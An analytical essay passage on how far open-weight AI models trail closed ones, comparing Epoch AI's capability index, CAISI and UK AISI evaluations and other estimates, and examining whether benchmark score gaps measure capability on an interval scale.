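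This design needs no conversion between benchmarks, and a new record on one of them doesn't change any earlier lag. But it relies on dates, and a date is wrong if nobody tested the model that would have come first. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed each pair. They overruled it in some cases, always to keep a pair it had marked for removal.

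They assign each lag to the date of the open model. Using the closed model's date would be more interesting, since it would show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, but nobody can know that yet. With that dating, counting only the levels that open models have already reached would make recent lags look too short, because the longest ones haven't ended.

Chance usually makes the measured lag slightly too long. The first model to reach a given score is often one that was lucky on that run, and a group with more tested models has more chances to be lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the closed models' dates come out too early.

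### Matching models on one scale

Epoch AI measured the lag on the ECI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest ECI and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's actual ECI estimate to be higher.

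The 5% rule favors open models when scores are uncertain. If every model's score were less certain, more pairs would count as matches and the measured lag would shrink, even though no model had changed. The stricter rule avoids this problem, but it treats a difference of a tenth of a point as real.

Epoch AI also measured the average gap in points, which needs no matching rule. The gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

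### From points to months

There are two ways to turn a gap in points into months. One is to divide the gap by the slope of the trend, so at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is 6.9 months. The other is to look up when a closed model was at the open model's level. Epoch AI did this and got four months for the same period.

Epoch AI's published scores show where the difference comes from. On 28 May the best open model with an ECI was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score in November 2025, with 153.5.

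| Method | Kimi K2.6's lag on 28 May |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by the slope | 6.6 months |
| Time since the best closed model was last no better | 6.3 months |
| The same, but a closed model up to 3 points ahead counts as matched | 3.7 months |
| Time since the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had passed | 9.7 months |

The first two rows nearly agree, so most of the difference between seven months and four comes from the tolerance for near misses rather than the conversion. The three-point allowance stands in for Epoch AI's significance test. The last row uses the same scores but gives more than twice the lag in the third. It counts from GPT-5's release, whereas the second row counts from when a better model replaced GPT-5. People who say that an open model "matches GPT-5" and count from GPT-5's release are using the longer measure.

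A lag measured by release dates can also jump, because the frontier rises in steps. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. Of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 was the first to reach GLM-5.1's level, eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored 150.01, the first would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 4.6 months. Dividing that 0.07-point difference by the slope gives a change of only two days.

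The slope also has a weakness, because it assumes that the frontier moved at the average pace. DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite in December 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues count this as the first time that open models closed the gap. But GPT-4o was already more than seven months old. The score gap was tiny despite the long lag because closed models of that type had hardly improved in the meantime.

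In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 7 points and 3.5 months since January 2023. But 7 points is six months of progress at the faster pace of 14 points a year, and 14 months at the pace of 6 points a year before reasoning models. The reported lag is shorter partly because of the tolerance for near misses, and partly because Epoch AI averaged the lag only over levels that open models had already reached, while it averaged the point gap over all dates, including those when open models had not yet caught up.

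### The disagreement about early 2025

The threshold study found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, but Cloutier and colleagues found that open models have kept catching up faster. Both used R1 and o1-preview. The threshold study put R1 4.3 months behind, while Cloutier and colleagues counted 8.5 months until the updated R1 closed the gap.

R1 matched o1-preview on some benchmarks but trailed it on their average. The threshold study credits R1 with every score that it was the first open model to reach. The scores R1 missed enter the study later, with longer lags, under the date of whichever open model reached them. This makes the gap look smallest when a strong open model comes out and larger afterwards. A composite, by contrast, records nothing until the whole average has caught up. The method therefore probably explains some of the dip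 in the gap in January 2025, but not all of it, because the public and private benchmarks showed the same pattern separately.

Epoch AI's October estimate puts the smallest gap even earlier, in the summer of 2024. By that estimate, Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. SemiAnalysis gave Llama 3.1 405B a composite score of 86, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

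The trends since then disagree because they follow different models. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to pass the first model of an era. When the updated R1 did so in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already further ahead, and the 8.5-month figure does not reflect their lead. Epoch AI's estimates rose only from about three months to four, which is well within the first estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also averaged over levels for the first estimate and over days for the second. Neither a widening nor a narrowing gap is well established.

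### Public and private benchmarks

The largest difference within any one study is the threshold study's gap between private and public benchmarks. Its researchers suspect that open developers train towards the public ones. Without seeing a test question, a developer can build *environments* (collections of practice tasks with automatic checks) that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks, and reward the model for solving them. The model gets better at that kind of task, so its score rises by more than its general ability. Removing memorised answers doesn't correct for this.

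*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which the leading American developers pay very large sums for new environments, and the developers who follow them, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese developers to keep up on any benchmark that someone can build an environment to mirror. He presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American developers do, but calls it naive to attribute their success to this, since their models are also strong in use.

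The best official evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on a set of benchmarks it had committed to before seeing the results. It found that the model was about 8 months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

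CAISI's method resembles the ECI's but works on individual tasks. Each task has its own difficulty, all tasks have the same slope, and each of five subject areas counts equally. A 400-point increase on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The table below regroups CAISI's nine benchmarks. The six in the first row are SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, another science test and three mathematics tests.

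| Benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public tests, average | 87.2% | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 63% | 46% | – |

V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the six public tests and 16 to 17 points behind on the two that are not public. An average over all nine tests would give a gap of under 5 points and hide both results. Lambert has made this argument about other models too, and Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, recommends "no averaging across our evaluation suite".

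Much of what looks like strong evidence of training towards public tests in this table might instead reflect how easy most of those tests are. Opus 4.6 scores above 90% on four of the six, which leaves little room for a stronger model to pull ahead. On the other two, V4 Pro is 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 2 points ahead on the science test. The hacking puzzles are public but hard, and V4 Pro is 14 points behind on them. V4 Pro also scores close to GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, on both public and private tests. If DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to SWE-bench Verified much more than OpenAI had tuned its small model, V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini should be larger there than on PortBench, but it is 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and 3 points on PortBench.

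The threshold study has a similar problem, because all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private. Nobody can tell whether open models trail on them because the tests are private or because they test reasoning. The study also lists errors that would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. To keep private tasks secret, testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform worse. Developers of closed models may also have had some exposure to private tests, since OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath.

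Faulty hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI accepts that open models do worse on private benchmarks and says its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low. So there is likely a real difference between public and private results, but training towards the tests is probably not enough to double the lag.

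### Kimi K3 and Fable 5

Cloutier and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this to the better products Anthropic has built around its model and to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work, especially public ones that developers can train towards.

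If the first reason is correct, the composite is still right about the model, because the staff were judging the product. The same thing happened at the start of the era, when GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on these benchmarks without giving users a better experience. But other tests of Kimi K3 and Fable 5 also put Fable 5 ahead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published and found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them.

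A result like SemiAnalysis's is easy to get with four benchmarks. About 42% of random draws of four from Moonshot's 35 benchmarks would include at least two that Kimi K3 won, and two wins by wide margins can outweigh two narrow losses. Cloutier and colleagues chose their benchmarks by taste and popularity, and preferred newer ones to limit memorisation. That is sensible, but four benchmarks are still a small sample.

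In cybersecurity, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. On 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never achieved full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. The agencies based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on only one benchmark, so its position on their scale is uncertain, but the raw differences are large.

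### One open model, five lags

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, trails closed models depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks up the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the method described above. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares cyber abilities, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives further details of that comparison.

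| Source | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Clark, on UK AISI's results | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four agentic benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Four subject areas | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

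SemiAnalysis and CAISI used different benchmarks and formulas but arrived at the same closed model. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have put it less than about two months behind. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 well below even Opus 4.6.

Estimates from the autumn are mostly at the longer end. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index to place GLM-5.3, the best open model, six to seven months behind closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. UK AISI thinks the cyber gap has narrowed, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

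### When the scale itself changes

Rankings change even faster than composite scores. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September because American developers had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The index also changes its tests. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Between the two reports, Artificial Analysis revised the index and added tests on which Chinese models did poorly. The newer Kimi model can hardly be 7 points worse than the April one, so the increase in the gap from 6 points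 to 18 reflects both real progress at the frontier and a change of scale.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, avoided this by using the first version of another Artificial Analysis index for all models since May 2024, as HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports. On that fixed scale, open models were mostly two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so it had not matched Fable 5, which was less than two months old. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the following month. Epoch AI's daily average includes this waiting time, which a lag measured at release leaves out.

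In *Prediction*, Dborin used a popular chart of the lag on the Intelligence Index to predict when the lag would disappear, and the headline gave 3 December 2026 as the date an open frontier model would come out. On that day, Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337 on Raschka's fixed scale.

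## Whether equal gains in score mean equal gains in capability

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 index points, but that lead may not correspond to a definite amount of capability. A point may represent more capability in one part of a scale than in another, and capability may not be a single quantity at all. The same doubts apply to every gap in the cases so far, whether measured in percentage points, logits, ECI points or months.

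### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the numbers' meaning. An *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only ranks things, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts but the zero is a convention. Multiplying Celsius temperatures by one constant and adding another converts them to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

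Placing a new model on an older model's scale requires an interval scale because the calculation divides one gap by another. The step from 20°C to 30°C is half the step from 100°C to 120°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). Squaring the Celsius readings would keep their order but lower the ratio from 0.5 to 0.11.

Averaging gains across benchmarks also requires equal gains in score to mean equal gains in capability. Suppose a reference model scores 50% on one benchmark and 80% on another. Model X scores 70% and 80%, and model Y scores 50% and 95%. X has the larger average gain in percentage points (10 against 7.5), but Y has the larger average gain in logits (0.78 against 0.42). The ranking reverses even though converting to logits preserves the order of scores on each benchmark.

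Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, since they often give useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians reject his whole approach. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use these categories to guide the design of statistical software ignore long-standing criticisms. The dispute is mostly about whether an average can show that one group is ahead of another. The reference-model calculation requires more, because it treats the average as a distance.

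### Why a score may rank models without measuring the gaps

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. The score has to reflect the skill that the benchmark tests, and that skill has to reflect the capability people care about. If these relationships are loose, the higher scorer is still probably more capable, but measuring the size of the gap requires relationships almost as tight as a physical law. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

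*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) had made a similar case in February, using the 300 problems of FrontierMath. A model that gains 20 points has solved 60 more problems, but the score alone doesn't show whether it became much better at mathematics in general or picked up one skill that 60 similar problems needed.

Lewis argues that this objection also applies to the ECI, even though its equation converts scores into capability, because the conversion uses the logistic curve to determine how much capability each gain in score represents. This means the ECI assumes, for example, that a rise from 27% to 50% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88% on the same benchmark.

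Data could in principle show which curve is right. Chess organisations switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But Lewis notes that AI benchmark scores are noisy near 0% and 100%, where the candidate curves differ most. Ho and colleagues tried a "clipped linear" curve, on which the score rises in a straight line with capability from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on data not used to make it, this curve did as well as the logistic one (R² of 0.868 and 0.864).

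A benchmark's slope cancels out of a ratio of raw-point gains if scores follow the straight line, and out of a ratio of logit gains if they follow the logistic curve. Because the two curves fit equally well, the fit doesn't show whether raw points or logits are the right choice.

### Tests that change along with the models

The fit also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, except that it may be shifted or stretched. Lewis argues that without this assumption the scores determine only the order of the models, and many different spacings would fit. There is no obvious reason why science questions, spreadsheet work and abstract puzzles should all have curves of the same shape.

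The assumption is especially important because benchmark designers want tests that separate current models from one another, so the tests change as the models do. If new benchmarks became steeper as well as harder, scores could climb quickly while capability grew at a steady pace. The ECI can separate the two effects only by relying on the shared curve.

Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024, when the ECI's growth sped up. Reasoning models appeared around then, as did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit such models. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on extreme values. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends at about the score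 where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin. Both accelerations may therefore come from the tests, in which case neither confirms the other.

This evidence is suggestive but weak, as Lewis concedes. The newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case the fit correctly allows for it. The older ones may also look flatter because most of the models tested on them scored near the top or bottom.

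Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, so no single benchmark drives the trend. They also split recent benchmarks into those that developers report and those they don't, and fitted each group separately. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about 3 ECI points, which was within the range that random splits produced. Neither check would detect a tilt that all the newer benchmarks share. Lizka makes the same point about combining benchmarks in general, and guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent pieces of evidence.

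### How much the replies rescue

Lewis concedes that the choice of curve is a relatively minor problem. A different shared curve would change the fine detail, such as the distance between two neighbouring models, but the index would look much the same overall. When Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values.

A correlation this high supports the overall rise and the rough order of the models, but it can't show that 10 points near 110 represent the same gain in capability as 10 points near 160, or that progress follows a straight line. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 100 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, although the last step between squares (from 99² to 100²) is 66 times as large as the first.

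It offers more comfort for the reference-model calculation, which normally compares two gaps that lie next to each other. Squaring turns the equal steps from 80 to 90 and from 90 to 100 into steps of 1,700 and 1,900, which differ by only 12%. So if the distortion is smooth, an older model that is close to the reference model gives a safer unit than a distant one. (Too close, and noise in the scores takes over.)

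Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear and that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. If the logistic curve holds, the ECI is an interval scale of success on benchmarks, because a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and about 8 on the steeper ARC-AGI. The fit doesn't show whether equal steps in those odds are equally impressive or equally useful.

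Lizka is less worried about measures with natural units, such as METR's time horizons. But treating minutes as amounts of capability gives odd results. Lewis points out that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case each doubling of the time horizon would be a roughly equal step in ability.

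An earlier comparison was inconclusive about whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the larger step, partly because the measurements were noisy. Even with perfect measurements, the answer would depend on the choice of scale. The last two rows of this table use METR's 2025 estimates.

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, from Ho and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
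| Time horizon in minutes | 5.2 | 132 | 25 |
| Time horizon in doublings | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

Ho and colleagues were puzzled that their scale showed GPT-5 as the larger step, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggested that the many notable models released in between had made it seem a smaller advance, or that their estimates for older models were unreliable. Lewis argues more simply that the assumptions behind the scale set the size of the steps, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

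This also limits the value of the informal unit that Ho and colleagues suggest, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. People who have used both models have a sense of how big that jump was, but their impression also includes speed and price, which benchmark scores leave out. A score gain half as large at the frontier also may not be half the improvement they remember.

Rough comparisons are the most reliable. Lewis accepts that people can rank some gaps by size without a proper unit. For instance, the United States and North Korea differ much more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, it can be sound to conclude that a new model is clearly a bigger step than the last release, even when it isn't sound to say the step is 1.4 times as big. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary for a broader public, because a doubling of unemployment needs no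 interpretation.

### One number or several

A better unit would not help if models differ in several abilities that rise separately. But the evidence for a single ability is fairly strong. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Part of this agreement is trivial, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A benchmark whose scores run from 2019 to 2025 will therefore agree with most others.

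In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for variation in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. Burnham used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Burnham converted the scores to logits and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

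The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the main benchmarks, so a model scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks. The second component had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest part of FrontierMath. A colleague of Burnham's recognised the pattern as "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

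Burnham calls the second component only borderline significant, because it was barely larger than the components of random data. The analysis may understate specialisation, though, because filling in missing scores with those of similar models makes models look more alike than they are. The number of abilities found also depends on which tests are included. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three abilities in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that year found one.

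Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) supports the pattern for Claude. It compares the models' software engineering and math indexes with their general ECI. The advantage in software engineering has lasted through most generations, but the weakness in math may be shrinking, since the math indexes of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are within a point of their general ECI. Anyone who adjusts a new Claude model's score based on the pattern in older ones could therefore overcorrect.

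Burnham sees two possible reasons why one number summarizes a model's benchmark scores so well. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities together because customers want them all. Past scores look about the same either way, but the difference matters for an estimate from a few benchmarks. A large gain in coding is good evidence of gains elsewhere under the first explanation, but under the second only as long as developers keep working on everything. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second.

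### Four axes, with humans on the same scale

A group of independent researchers extended the ECI's equation to four abilities at the end of August 2026 and included human test-takers in the fit. In this four-axis model, each benchmark has a difficulty and four positive weights, which say how much it draws on each ability. Leaving aside the score for random guessing,

logit(expected score) = sum of (weight × ability) − difficulty

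so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers needed more than one axis because people and AI models find different things hard. Average people score 77% on the first ARC-AGI and 100% on a picture-based test of simple physics. Highly skilled people working outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, below random guessing. The same group had earlier put humans on a single scale with all the benchmarks. Average people appeared more capable than domain experts on that scale, because the average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

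The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on agentic work. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed average people but not experts. A single position on one scale could not show all of these differences. However, the tests measure less than the axis names suggest. Every model since 2023 beats the human groups on the scientific axis, but this probably reflects how much the models can recall more than their ability to do science.

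The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. Some of that advantage probably comes from including humans, whose profile differs so much from the AI models', so the result doesn't show that comparing AI models requires four numbers.

The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the fit must estimate four abilities. Repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that people with more expertise are at least as good at everything as those with less, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places on the agentic axis. The second assumption is a problem when placing a new model with few scores, because it partly determines the placement.

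Reporting several scores also leaves open how to combine them, since the scores don't determine how much weight mathematics should get relative to coding. As Lewis understands it, the ECI ignores vision benchmarks when it scores a model that can't process images, which treats vision as a separate skill. Giving the model zero on those benchmarks would treat vision as part of general ability, and either choice is defensible.

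### A specialised reference model

The choice of weights affects even a new model with no speciality. In this invented example, a scale gives coding and mathematics equal weight, and one point on the scale equals one percentage point of the average. The reference model is a coding specialist, and the new model is equally good at both.

| Model | Position | Coding benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
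|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 140 | 40% | 40% |
| Reference model | 150 | 56% | 44% |
| New model | 156, not yet known | 56% | 56% |

Someone who estimates the new model's position from four shared benchmarks gets a different answer for each mix:

| Shared set | Reference model's gain over the older model | New model's gain over the reference model | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coding, one mathematics | 13 | 3 | 152.3 |
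| Two of each | 10 | 6 | 156.0 |
| One coding, three mathematics | 7 | 9 | 162.9 |

The estimates span 10.6 points, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year, even though every score is accurate and none is near saturation. When coding benchmarks dominate the mix, the reference model is unusually strong, which shrinks the new model's gain and enlarges the unit, as before. Both effects reverse when mathematics dominates. A reference model that scored 50% on both kinds of benchmark would give an estimate of 156 for every mix.

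The ECI removes the error here because its unit isn't set by one specialist. It would place the new model at about 156 with any of the three sets. But it would still misplace the specialist, whose true position is 150. It would put the specialist at about 153 if three of its four scores were in coding and at about 147 if three were in mathematics.
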